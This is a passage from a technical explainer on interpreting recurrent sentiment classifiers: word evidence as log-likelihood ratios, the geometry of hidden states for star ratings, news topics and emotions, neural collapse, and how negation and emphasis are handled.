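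$$\frac{P(\text{pos} \mid x_1, \dots, x_T)}{P(\text{neg} \mid x_1, \dots, x_T)} = \frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})} \times \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid \text{pos})}{P(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid \text{neg})}$$

Nobody can estimate the last factor by counting, because almost every review is a unique sequence of words. The usual way out is to assume that words are independent given the label: once we know that a review is positive, one of its words tells us nothing about the others. The probability of the sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its words, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

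$$\text{log-odds} = \ln \frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x_t) \qquad \text{where} \qquad L(x) = \ln \frac{P(x \mid \text{pos})}{P(x \mid \text{neg})}$$

The first term is the prior log-odds, which is zero if positive and negative reviews are equally common. $L(x)$ is the word's log-likelihood ratio, the exact amount of evidence the word provides. For "delicious" it is ln 4 = +1.39. If "slow" is twice as frequent in negative reviews, its ratio is −0.69. If "the" is equally frequent in both, its ratio is 0. With even priors, a review containing each of these words once has log-odds of 0.69, or odds of 2:1 that it is positive.

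A classifier that estimates these ratios from word counts and adds them up is called naive Bayes, after its naive assumption of independence. It has the same form as the bag-of-words model, with the prior log-odds as the constant $b$ and $L(x)$ as the weight of each word.

Kiritchenko, Zhu and Mohammad (2014), in *Sentiment Analysis of Short Informal Texts*, built a sentiment lexicon this way from 1.6 million tweets, using emoticons as labels. They scored each word by its log-likelihood ratio in base 2. "Great" scored 1.177, so it was about 2.3 times as frequent in positive tweets as in negative ones, and "terrible" scored −1.766, so it was about 3.4 times as frequent in negative tweets.

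Sequential hypothesis testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also adds up log-likelihood ratios. Observations arrive one at a time, and the test stops as soon as the total crosses an upper or lower limit. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94. Two occurrences of "delicious" would bring the total to 2.77, and a third would end the test. When the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates uses fewer of them on average. A sentiment network does the same addition without the limits. It processes the whole review, so late words can reverse a result that Wald's test would already have given.

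### When a displacement is a weight

The interpretation to test is that a word's average displacement, projected on the readout vector, is the network's learned weight for that word:

$$w \cdot s(x) \approx \beta_x$$

The projection works as a word's weight only if the network forgets little and responds to the word in much the same way whatever its current state. The Yelp LSTM comes close to meeting the first condition along its slowest mode, but gated networks meet the second only in part. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of each test review, their GRU's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model. Those four points come from responding to words differently depending on what came before. The result also suggests that the GRU's responses that don't depend on word order are together about as informative as bag-of-words weights.

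The weight equals the log-likelihood ratio only if the words are also independent given the label, and real words are not. Suppose that "hidden" and "gem" occur only in the phrase "hidden gem", which is eight times as common in positive reviews. Each word has a log-likelihood ratio of ln 8 = 2.08, so naive Bayes adds 4.16 to the log-odds and gives odds of 64:1 when the correct odds are 8:1.

A model trained to predict the labels of whole reviews learns to avoid this double counting. A bag-of-words model might give "hidden" and "gem" a weight of 1.04 each. A recurrent network might not move at "hidden" and then move by 2.08 at "gem", or do the reverse. All these solutions give the correct odds, so the reviews alone do not determine the weight of either word. Two equally accurate networks could therefore have quite different average displacements for "gem".

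Repetition causes a similar problem. One of the strongest negative phrases that Murdoch and Szlam extracted from their Yelp LSTM was "horrible horrible horrible". A reviewer who has written "horrible" twice is quite likely to write it again, so the third occurrence adds much less evidence than the first. A bag-of-words model adds the full weight each time, but a recurrent network can respond less to each repetition. Its average displacement for "horrible" would then combine strong first responses with weak later ones.

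The overall scale of the weights is uncertain too. An overconfident network might produce logits twice as large as the true log-odds. All its weights would then be twice as large as they should be, though its predicted labels would be the same. So only the relative sizes of the weights are worth comparing with likelihood ratios.

In theory, having unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews should not affect the word weights. Three positive reviews for every negative one add ln 3 = 1.10 to the prior log-odds and leave every word's likelihood ratio unchanged. However, when Ming and colleagues balanced the classes and retrained their Yelp GRU, its word groups changed. Part of this change may be due to chance differences between training runs, but it suggests that training does not fully separate the prior from the evidence from individual words.

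### Agreement with word counting

Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose their positive and negative words by their coefficients in a bag-of-words classifier. The words' opposite effects on the Yelp LSTM are therefore good evidence that the network does something like word counting, but they are not evidence that either model treats words as a human reader would. If positive reviews in the data happened to mention "Tuesday" more often, both models would learn to treat "Tuesday" as positive.

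The choice of words also makes agreement easier to find. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo probed the 100 words with the highest coefficients and the 100 with the lowest, from a vocabulary of 90,000. Two models are much more likely to agree about "awesome" and "awful" than about the thousands of words with small coefficients.

Even if the average displacements of positive and negative words have opposite signs, the network could also be just counting the words in each group rather than giving each word its own weight. Eisenstein (2016) worked out the assumptions that justify classifying a text by counting its words from a positive list and a negative list, in *Unsupervised Learning for Lexicon-Based Classification*. One assumption is that every word on a list is equally predictive. Eisenstein notes that this is rarely true, which is why classifiers that learn a separate weight for each word usually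 do better. To show that a network has learned separate weights, a researcher has to compare it with the bag-of-words model word by word.

Murdoch and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they compared LSTM word scores with bag-of-words weights. None of the scores is an average displacement, but the forget-gate-corrected score is similar. On the Stanford sentences, contextual decomposition had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights, against 0.49 for the corrected score from the same LSTM. Much of the disagreement on these sentences therefore came from the corrected score rather than the network. On Yelp, the corrected score correlated slightly more strongly with the weights than contextual decomposition did (0.56 against 0.52), but that still leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained.

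The phrase "used to be my favorite" shows how context can affect a word's score. "Favorite" had a regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile, yet the four older methods rated it as neutral or highly negative in this phrase. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Averaging over many reviews would hide most of this error if people usually write "favorite" as praise, but it would not help with a word that often appears in such phrases.

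### Agreement with people

The next step is to compare average displacements with human ratings of the same words. The studies by Ming, Maheswaranathan, Aitken and their colleagues do not include this comparison, so the best available evidence comes from simpler models with the same problem.

In *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses*, Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of deriving word scores from ratings of whole texts. They used EmoBank, a collection of about ten thousand sentences with human ratings for emotion. They compared the derived scores with a separate set of human ratings of 13,915 individual words.

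| Method | How it scores a word | Correlation with human valence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean binary rating | Share of the texts containing the word that are above the median | 0.31 |
| Regression weights | Coefficient in a bag-of-words regression | 0.36 |
| Mean star rating | Average rating of the texts containing the word | 0.39 |
| Feed-forward network | Output of a trained network when the word is the whole text | 0.64 |

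The second row matters most here because the studies of sentiment networks used bag-of-words coefficients as their standard of comparison. In this test, the coefficients shared only about 13% of their variance with human judgement. The figure would probably be higher for Yelp, because the two-class Yelp set is more than fifty times as large. Ten thousand sentences contain few examples of most words, which makes the coefficients noisy. Even so, a network could match the coefficients perfectly and still predict people's word ratings poorly.

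Sedoc and colleagues attribute the feed-forward network's lead mainly to its word embeddings, which came from a model trained on 600 billion words of web text. If "superb" never occurs in the rated sentences but has an embedding close to that of "excellent", the network can still give it a sensible score. The network averages the embeddings of a text's words and ignores their order, so it is not recurrent. But the same method would work on a recurrent network, by giving it a one-word review and recording the logit. This measures the response from the starting state, which may differ from the average response in the middle of a review.

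Human ratings are uncertain too. *Augmenting semantic lexicons using word embeddings and transfer learning* (2021) uses a lexicon in which 50 people rated how happy each word is, on a nine-point scale. The ratings of a single word had a standard deviation of 1.38 on average, so the mean of 50 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2. That error is small compared with the gap between "terrible" and "great", but most words in the lexicon score between 4 and 6, where it is enough to change the order of many pairs. Even a perfect measure of valence would therefore have a correlation below 1 with these ratings.

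People are also poor at guessing which words predict a label. In a talk at the Sentiment Analysis Symposium, Baldridge (2014) presented a small study by Lillian Lee in which two people proposed lists of words for sorting reviews. One list, with words such as "dazzling" and "unwatchable", was 58% accurate, and a longer one reached 64%. Both lists consist of words with an obvious sentiment, so their accuracy was probably low because many reviews contain few of these words, or contain both positive and negative ones. Learned weights can also draw on thousands of weaker clues that nobody would think to list.

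### Weights that come from the dataset

Some of those clues have little to do with sentiment. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU responded differently to "stars" when it followed "zero" or "five". The labels in the Yelp data come from star ratings, so a reviewer who writes "five stars" is practically stating the label, even though most people would call "five" a neutral word. A large weight on "five" is therefore correct as evidence about the label but doesn't describe what the word means. The average displacement of "five" may even understate its importance, because the word also changes how the network responds to "stars".

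A more striking example is "lakota", the name of a Native American people, in the empathy lexicon that Sedoc and colleagues built. They trained their network on people's written reactions to news stories, with ratings of how much empathy each writer felt. "Lakota" scored 6.70 on a scale from 1 to 7, one of the highest scores in the lexicon. The researchers attribute this to writers naming the people who had suffered in the stories. A different selection of stories would have put different names at the top. "The whole family", one of Murdoch and Szlam's strongest positive phrases on the Stanford sentences, probably has a similar origin, since critics use it when they recommend a film.

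Other words do express sentiment, but the sentiment depends on the subject. Kiritchenko and colleagues give the example of "unpredictable", which is praise for a film's ending and a complaint about a car's steering. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (2020) presents a method that finds words whose sentiment in a given domain differs from their entry in a general lexicon, and corrects the entries. This raised accuracy by 17.98% on average on sentences that contained at least one word that any of the compared methods had detected. The effect on all sentences would be smaller, but a general-purpose rating is the wrong weight for some words in any particular dataset.

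Averaging can hide this variation when a network is trained on several subjects at once. Suppose that "unpredictable" occurs 300 times in positive film reviews and 100 times in negative ones, but 50 times in positive car reviews and 250 times in negative ones, and that positive and negative reviews contain the same total number of words within each subject. The log-likelihood ratio is then +1.10 for films and −1.61 for cars. Over the whole collection, the word occurs 350 times on each side, so its ratio is zero. A network that can distinguish film reviews from car reviews by the earlier words could produce the correct displacement in both cases. Its average displacement over the 700 uses would still be only −0.06, which would make it look as if the network had learned to give "unpredictable" almost no weight.

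Negation has the same effect within a single subject. Kiritchenko and colleagues scored "good" at 0.825 over all tweets, 1.167 outside negated passages and −1.414 inside them.

### Where similar displacements come from

If "delicious" and "tasty" produce nearly the same displacement, the network may have learned similar embeddings for them, or the similarity may arise only when the update rule processes the embeddings. In the linear approximation, the displacement is $J^{\text{inp}} x$, where the input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ depends on the state but the embedding $x$ does not. For example, if a hidden unit's row of the input Jacobian is (1, 0), two words with embeddings (1, 5) and (1, −5) both move the unit by 1, although their embeddings are far apart. In another state, the row might be (1, 0.2), and the words would then move the unit by 2 and 0, respectively.

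How much of a displacement comes from the embedding and how much from the input Jacobian is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling every embedding and halving all the weights that apply to it leaves every displacement unchanged. Aitken and colleagues accordingly describe their networks as arranging the two jointly, so that each word pushes the state in a useful direction. Their networks for artificial data had no embedding layer. Each word was a list of zeros with a single 1, so all pairs of words were equally different. In the two-class version, "good" and "bad" still pushed the state in opposite directions along a line, as in networks trained on real reviews. A network can therefore learn such displacements from the labels alone, at least with a vocabulary of three words that all occur often.

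Embeddings matter more when they are pretrained. Murdoch and colleagues started their Stanford LSTM from embeddings that another model had learned from a large collection of ordinary text, so some of the similarity between words existed before sentiment training began. To learn what sentiment training contributed, a researcher would have to compare the displacements with those of a network whose embeddings started at random. Comparing displacements at several states would also help, since words with nearly identical embeddings will move the network similarly in all of them.

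### Meaning or label statistic

The best argument for calling these weights meanings is that they still predict sentiment in reviews the network has never seen. Valence is part of what "delicious" means, and a network whose state moves towards the positive end whenever it reads the word has captured that part in a usable form. A network can learn this without sentiment labels, as Radford and colleagues showed when they found a sentiment unit in an LSTM trained to predict the next byte of text.

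The vectors behind the scores also group words sensibly. Murdoch and colleagues used contextual decomposition to calculate each word's average contribution to the final hidden state, then looked for the words with the most similar averages. The nearest neighbours of "entertaining" included "intelligent", "engaging" and "funny", and those of "bad" included "awful", "dull" and "tired". They present these lists as anecdotal evidence. The lists also show that the averages capture little of a word's meaning, since "intelligent" and "funny" are not synonyms in most settings but both praise a film in a review.

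One objection to reading the weights as word meanings is that they depend on the training labels, and meanings do not. Training on the same Yelp reviews labelled by city would give "delicious" a new weight, probably close to zero, though its meaning would be the same. "Lobster" might become strong evidence for Boston. The procedure for computing average displacements does not distinguish a weight that reflects valence from one that reflects geography or a reviewer's habit of restating the star rating.

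Human-rated lexicons are more like average displacements than they seem. In *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best‒Worst Scaling*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people rate words by their association with sentiment, which a word can have without expressing any. "Holiday" is typically associated with positive sentiment and "death" with negative, because of the sentences they tend to occur in. A network's weights reflect only one collection of reviews, so training it on more varied text should bring its average displacements closer to people's ratings, which reflect a lifetime of varied text and experience.

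An average displacement is more accurately called "learned evidence about the label" than "meaning". Researchers could measure how closely the two coincide for a given network, and words like "five" and "unpredictable" would be the most useful to test. For most words, human ratings and label frequencies agree, so a displacement that matches either reveals little. Where they conflict, a network that has learned only the label statistics will follow the frequencies. Testing it on a different kind of review, such as car reviews instead of film reviews, would show which of its weights still work.

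## Star ratings, news topics and emotions

With two classes, the evidence in a word is a single number. A network that predicts star ratings has five logits, and one word can raise the logit for two stars while lowering the logit for one star. Researchers therefore have to plot the word's average displacement as an arrow, with a direction as well as a length. Aitken and colleagues drew these plots for networks that classified text by star rating, news topic or emotion. All the networks added up evidence as they read, in a space with far fewer dimensions than the hidden state. The shape of that space depended on the labels and on which words tended to occur with each label. These findings held for GRUs, LSTMs and UGRNNs.

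### Star ratings

The usual training loss treats the five ratings as unrelated categories. It depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct rating, so the loss on a five-star review is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to four stars or to one star. The network can therefore learn about the order of the ratings only from the words in the reviews.

In networks trained on real reviews with ratings from one star to five, Aitken and colleagues found that the average displacements of words spread out in a plane rather than along a single line. The plane's two dimensions correspond roughly to sentiment and intensity. "Good" and "awesome" are both positive, but "good" is evidence for a moderate rating and "awesome" for an extreme one. "Poor" and "horrible" differ in the same way, so several uses of "poor" do not add up to one "horrible".

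The researchers reproduced this with an artificial language in which each word has a sentiment score ($S$) and an intensity score ($I$). "Good" has the scores (1, −0.5), so the text "good good" totals (2, −1) and is labeled four stars. "Awesome" has the scores (2, 1) and is labeled five stars by itself. The two texts have the same total sentiment and differ only in intensity.

It is easy to write down a readout that behaves this way. Number the ratings from $k = -2$ for one star to $k = 2$ for five stars, and let

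$$\text{logit}_k = kS + k^2 I$$

Positive sentiment favours the high ratings, and positive intensity favours both ends of the scale over the middle. If "poor" and "horrible" are mirror images of "good" and "awesome", the logits are:

| Text | Total (S, I) | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good good | (2, −1) | −8 | −3 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| awesome | (2, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | **8** |
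| poor | (−1, −0.5) | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| poor, four times | (−4, −2) | 0 | **2** | 0 | −6 | −16 |
| horrible | (−2, 1) | **8** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Repeating "poor" four times raises the probability of two stars from 42% to 79%, but one star never becomes the most likely rating.

A single line could also separate the five ratings. With $\text{logit}_k = kS - k^2/2$, the predicted rating changes at sentiment totals of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. But this network can't assign a high probability to three stars. At $S = 0$ the probability is 40%, whether the review is empty or says ten times that the place was okay. Multiplying all the logits by a constant would raise it, but by the same amount for both reviews. With a second dimension, moderate words can count as evidence for a middling rating. If "okay" has the scores (0, −1), one use raises the probability of three stars to 56% and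 three uses raise it to 91%.

If displacements in the plane simply add, "awesome" and "horrible" together total (0, 2). The formula then makes one star and five stars equally likely and three stars very unlikely, though a person would more likely guess three. To get such mixed reviews right, a network must respond to the second word differently because of the first, and a table of average displacements cannot show this effect.

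Aitken and colleagues could not reproduce the results for real reviews using sentiment scores alone. Their language of "good", "bad" and "neutral" had no intensity scores, and its displacements varied widely because they depended strongly on the current state.

One explanation is that networks trained on this language had to compute the intensity from the total. Suppose a network arranges the ratings along a curve in the plane, with intensity $I = S^2/4 - 1$, where $S$ is the total. When "good" takes the total from 3 to 4, the intensity rises by 1.75, because the review is becoming more extreme. When "good" takes the total from −4 to −3, the intensity falls by 1.75. "Good" therefore appears to have no effect on intensity when the two cases are averaged. In real reviews, the choice of word already conveys much of the intensity, so a word can produce a similar displacement wherever it occurs.

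### News topics

News topics have no natural order. AG News is a collection of short articles on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. In the three-topic version, Aitken and colleagues left out science and technology. One of their examples is an article about the sprinter Kostas Kederis leaving hospital before a meeting with Olympic investigators. The path of the hidden state ends in the sports region of the plot.

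The artificial version of this task has one kind of evidence word for each class and one neutral word, and the label is the class with the most evidence. A person doing the task on paper might keep three running totals. The network needs only two numbers, because of how it turns logits into probabilities. With more than two classes, it uses the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

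Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose a text contains two words that are evidence for world news, one for sports and none for business, and the logits equal these counts. The logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting their average gives (1, 0, −1), with the same probabilities. After this subtraction the three logits always add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third. In general, $N$ classes need $N-1$ dimensions. The sentiment networks needed only a line because they had two classes.

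The same subtraction gives the direction in which each word should push the state. One word of evidence for world adds (1, 0, 0) to the counts, which becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) after subtracting the average. For sports, the result is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The dot product of these two vectors is −1/3 and each has a squared length of 2/3, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 and the angle is 120°. The three kinds of evidence word therefore push in three evenly spaced directions in a plane, and one word of each kind returns the state to where it started.

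Aitken and colleagues found this arrangement in the trained networks. Each evidence word pushed the state towards the readout vector of its own class, and neutral words barely moved it. The states filled a triangle with one class at each corner. We would expect this shape because a text of ten words can contain at most ten evidence words for any one class. The three texts made up entirely of one class's evidence words lie at the corners, and every other mixture falls between them.

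Networks trained on AG News had the same geometry. With all four topics, the triangle became a tetrahedron. The general name for this family of shapes is the simplex, and the angle between any two class directions has a cosine of $-1/(N-1)$:

| Unordered classes | Shape | Dimensions | Angle between class directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Line | 1 | 180° |
| 3 | Triangle | 2 | 120° |
| 4 | Tetrahedron | 3 | 109.5° |
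| 5 | Four-dimensional simplex | 4 | 104.5° |

The last row shows how much difference order makes, because five star ratings needed only two dimensions.

A regular simplex is equally wide in all its dimensions. If the topics are balanced and equally easy to tell apart, PCA should therefore split the variance evenly, with about half in each of two components for three topics and about a third in each of three components for four. An uneven split would mean that some topics are harder to separate than others.

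The network stores evidence in the same way as the two-class networks, except that it needs a slow mode for each dimension and its fixed points fill the whole simplex. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues start from this result in their study of networks that sort users' requests by purpose, but those networks do not entirely follow it.

With several classes, displacements are easy to misread because they show only relative evidence. Suppose a word is common in world and business articles and rare in sports articles. In counts it might add (1, 1, 0), which becomes (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) after subtracting the mean. Its displacement points directly away from sports, midway between the other two classes. The network cannot distinguish evidence for world and business from evidence against sports, and classification does not require it to. A word that adds (1, 1, 1) is common in every topic but has no displacement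 in the plane.

### Emotions

A text can express several emotions at once, or none. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had people label about 58,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Each comment has at most 30 words and punctuation marks in total. Most comments (83%) received one label, and 15% received two.

For a task like this, a network usually makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label, with $p_i = \sigma(z_i)$. Adding the same amount to every logit now changes the probabilities. If two logits go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both probabilities rise from 50% to 73%. So $N$ independent labels need $N$ dimensions.

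With two labels, the network has to distinguish four cases: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Aitken and colleagues found that the states filled a square, with one case at each corner. Three labels give a cube, and $N$ labels give a hypercube with $2^N$ corners. Evidence about one label moves the state along one edge, at right angles to the edges for the other labels. Aitken and colleagues trained their networks on a few emotions at a time. For all 27 emotions, the hypercube would have about 134 million corners, and nearly all of them would represent combinations that no comment has ever received.

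The square depends on the loss as well as the labels. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) studies networks that also assign several labels to one example, but with a softmax over all the labels. There, examples with a single label form a simplex, and an example with two labels lies at a scaled average of the two single-label positions. "Both" therefore falls between the two corners rather than at its own corner. "Neither" has no position, because this loss requires at least one correct label.

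Emotion words are less tidy than the words of an artificial language. Demszky and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each emotion, using a log-odds score divided by its standard error. "Great" was the top word for admiration (42) and "agree" was the top word for approval (24), so we would expect these two to push mainly along separate edges. "Sorry" scored 39 for remorse and 15 for sadness, so its displacement should be diagonal. "Not" was among the top five words for both approval (13) and disapproval (16). Its average displacement might point towards both labels, although a comment that uses "not" to approve of something is rarely also disapproving. (Because these scores measure statistical certainty as well as strength, a common word can outrank a rarer word that is better evidence.)

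### Predicting the shape from word counts

Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions before training a network, using latent semantic analysis (LSA). This method dates from around 1990, and its usual purpose is to find documents on similar subjects. It starts from a table $M$ with one row per word and one column per document, and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns:

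$$M = \sum_a \sigma_a\, u_a v_a^\top$$

The vector $u_a$ holds one number for each word, and $v_a$ holds one number for each column. Their outer product is a table in which every row is a multiple of $v_a$. The singular value $\sigma_a$ is the strength of this pattern. If two such patterns together reproduce nearly the whole data table, the data are effectively two-dimensional.

To predict the shape for a classifier, the columns have to stand for classes. Take an invented table in which each of five words occurs 50 times:

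| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horrible | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| poor | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| okay | 6 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| good | 4 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| awesome | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 18 |

Subtracting each row's average, 10, removes the part of each count that is the same for all classes and so carries no evidence for a softmax. Each row is then a combination of two profiles, (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and (2, −1, −2, −1, 2). The first rises steadily with the number of stars, and the second is high at both ends and low in the middle. "Awesome" is 3 times the first plus the second, and "good" is 2 times the first minus the second.

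The first two singular values are 16.1 and 10.6, and the rest are zero because the table was built from exactly two patterns. The sentiment pattern accounts for 70% of the squared variation and the intensity pattern for 30%. In real reviews, the remaining singular values would be small but not zero, and a researcher would have to decide how many patterns to keep.

For three unordered topics, suppose each has one evidence word that occurs 6 times in that topic and 3 times in each of the others. After subtracting the row averages, the singular values are 3, 3 and 0. The two patterns with nonzero values are equally strong, so the predicted shape is an equilateral triangle. For two independent and balanced emotions, the columns would be the four combinations of labels. The two main patterns separate comments with and without each emotion, which gives the two dimensions of the square.

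LSA is calculated from the dataset alone, without reference to a network. The two are linked because a word's row, as a set of relative frequencies, determines its log-likelihood ratios between classes, and a network that has learned those ratios will move its state accordingly. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives a similar link for models that predict the next word, using a table of which words can follow which contexts, centred in the same way. Under simplifying assumptions, training leads the model's vectors to reproduce the table's singular patterns, although the model never computes the table. In a small example about living things, the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

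They also showed that networks learn the strong patterns first during training. If star-rating networks do the same, they should learn to tell praise from complaint before they learn to tell "good" from "awesome".

### Another explanation for the simplex

The triangle and the tetrahedron could have a cause unrelated to words. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that in the last stage of training deep classifiers, the final-layer vectors for each class contract towards their average, while the class averages and the readout vectors tend towards equal angles. With balanced classes, the result is a regular simplex. The loss treats all classes alike, so if a network can place its training examples anywhere, it gains no advantage from putting two classes closer together than the others.

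Star ratings help to separate the two explanations. LSA predicts that the five ratings form a plane, and Aitken and colleagues found one. The symmetry of the loss alone would make five equally common ratings form a four-dimensional simplex, just as five topics do. That prediction probably fails because neural collapse theory assumes that the network fits every training label. A reviewer's choice between three and four stars is partly arbitrary, so no network can fit all the ratings without memorising individual reviews. The evidence that carries over to new reviews is mostly about sentiment and intensity.

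The loss also affects the geometry. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) analyses a loss designed for ordered labels. The network computes a single score $s$, and the probability that a rating is at most $k$ is $\sigma(\theta_k - s)$, where the thresholds $\theta_k$ rise with $k$. Under this loss, the ordered classes collapse onto a line. The plane in the star-rating networks therefore results from both the words in the reviews and a loss that gives each rating its own logit.

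### How a weight penalty removes dimensions

Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to the training loss, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. They usually use this L2 regularisation to prevent overfitting, but it can also change the geometry of the network's states. Aitken and colleagues found that in networks trained on four-topic AG News, a strong enough penalty made the states collapse from a tetrahedron into a plane, with the four topics arranged in a square.

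A small calculation shows why a penalty can remove a whole dimension when we might have expected it only to make everything a little smaller. Suppose one weight $a$ brings a pattern of evidence into the state and another weight $b$ reads it out. Their product $ab$ should match the pattern's strength $s$ in the data, and training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2 + \lambda(a^2 + b^2)$$

For a given product, the penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal, where it is $2\lambda ab$. The best product is $s - 2\lambda$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Patterns of strength 3 and 1 shrink to 2.5 and 0.5 when $\lambda = 0.25$, and to 2 and 0 when $\lambda = 0.5$, which removes the weaker pattern from the network. The weakest singular pattern should therefore disappear first as $\lambda$ increases, and for star ratings that would usually be intensity.

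Four topics can share a plane with only a small drop in the probability of the correct class. With readout vectors of length 1 in a tetrahedron, a state that points towards one class has a logit of 1 for that class and −1/3 for each of the others. In a square, the logits are 1 for the correct class, 0 for its two neighbours and −1 for the class opposite. Multiplying the logits by 5 gives the correct class a probability of 99.6% in the tetrahedron and 98.7% in the square.

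The square is also the best arrangement in two dimensions, according to Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*. They look for the arrangement of fixed-length class vectors that keeps each one as far as possible from the region spanned by the others. This is a regular simplex when there are enough dimensions for one, and a regular polygon in a plane. By this measure, the square has a separation of 1 and the tetrahedron 4/3.

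Later theory suggests that such collapses are a general effect of weight penalties in deep networks. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, proved that with more than two layers and more than two classes, the simplex is no longer optimal in the standard simplified model, because penalising the weights of many layers favours solutions with fewer dimensions. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended this result to the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. They argue that training still often finds the simplex because such solutions are more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives. Both papers analyse networks whose layers have separate weights, whereas a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every word, so the results apply to recurrent text classifiers only by analogy.

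If a penalty of this kind removes a network's intensity dimension, the average displacements of "good" and "awesome" will point in the same direction and differ only in length. A researcher could easily conclude that the reviews contain no separate evidence of intensity, when the setting of $\lambda$ caused the result. Running LSA on the same reviews would reveal the mistake.

### Unequal classes

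A regular simplex also requires balanced classes. When some classes are much more common than others, the class vectors differ in length and the angles between them become unequal. In extreme cases, the network no longer distinguishes the rare classes from each other, which is called minority collapse. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results and extends them to texts or images with several labels. It shows that, under the softmax loss for several labels, an example with two labels lies at a weighted average of the single-label positions, with weights that depend on how common each label is. The average is unweighted only when the labels are balanced.

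Admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief in the emotion data. In a table of raw word counts, its column would have entries around 30 times as large and contribute around 900 times as much to the squared variation, so LSA would mostly describe the common emotions. Dividing each column by its total fixes the scale but leaves the column for grief very noisy. The imbalance also makes training harder. The best model that Demszky and colleagues tested, a transformer, scored 0.86 out of 1 for gratitude and 0 for grief, which it tended to confuse with sadness. Grief is hard to detect partly because it is rare and partly because it has few words of its own. Only "died" and "rip" passed the researchers' threshold for a strong association.

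Combinations of labels can be unbalanced even when the labels themselves are equally common. Suppose a dataset contains only comments labelled with admiration, approval or both, and that 2% have both while the rest are split evenly. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the corresponding label is present and 0 when it is absent, so that the four possible combinations are the corners of a square. The difference $a - b$ has a variance of 0.98, while the sum $a + b$ has a variance of about 0.02. Nearly all the variation lies along one diagonal, so a network can do well using only a line between "admiration only" and "approval only". When all four combinations are equally common, including comments with neither label, the sum and the difference both have a variance of 0.5. This would explain why Aitken and colleagues had to balance the emotion data before their networks used the full square.

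## Negation, emphasis and position in the review

A table of average displacements gives "good" the same weight in "not good" as on its own. A network that only added up such weights would classify reviews about as well as a bag-of-words model, but the gated networks do better than that on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measure how much these networks rely on word order by shuffling the words, which breaks up phrases like "not bad" and "really awesome" without changing word counts.

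Shuffling lowered the accuracy of the LSTM, UGRNN and GRU by roughly four percentage points each. It made no clear difference to the vanilla RNN's accuracy.

The four-point drop from shuffling is larger than the GRU's 2.3-point lead over word counting (95.84% against 93.57%), probably because shuffling also creates false phrases. If a "not" from one sentence lands in front of "delicious" from another, the network will negate a word meant as praise. The 2.3-point lead is therefore a better estimate of what the GRU gains from word order.

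### A toy language with two modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first looked for the mechanism in an artificial language in which they knew the correct total after every word. The words "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome" have fixed values from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four, so "not the the good" lowers the total by 1. The networks read random sequences of 50 words and had to output the running total after each word, which gave them much more guidance than a review's single label for the whole text.

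The trained GRU kept the total on a line attractor. Words with values moved the state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line. The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and four after "not", as the rules of the language require. During that time, a word affected the total differently than it would have with the state on the line.

The sideways displacements belonged to specific modes of the recurrent Jacobian. "Extremely" mainly activated a mode that decays almost immediately, and removing that mode from the state eliminated the word's effect on "bad". "Not" activated a pair of modes that oscillate as they decay. Without this pair, "not" no longer affected a "bad" several words later. An oscillation may suit this version of "not" because the word's effect has to stop after exactly four words, and exponential decay would be too gradual.

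### Finding the modifiers in real reviews

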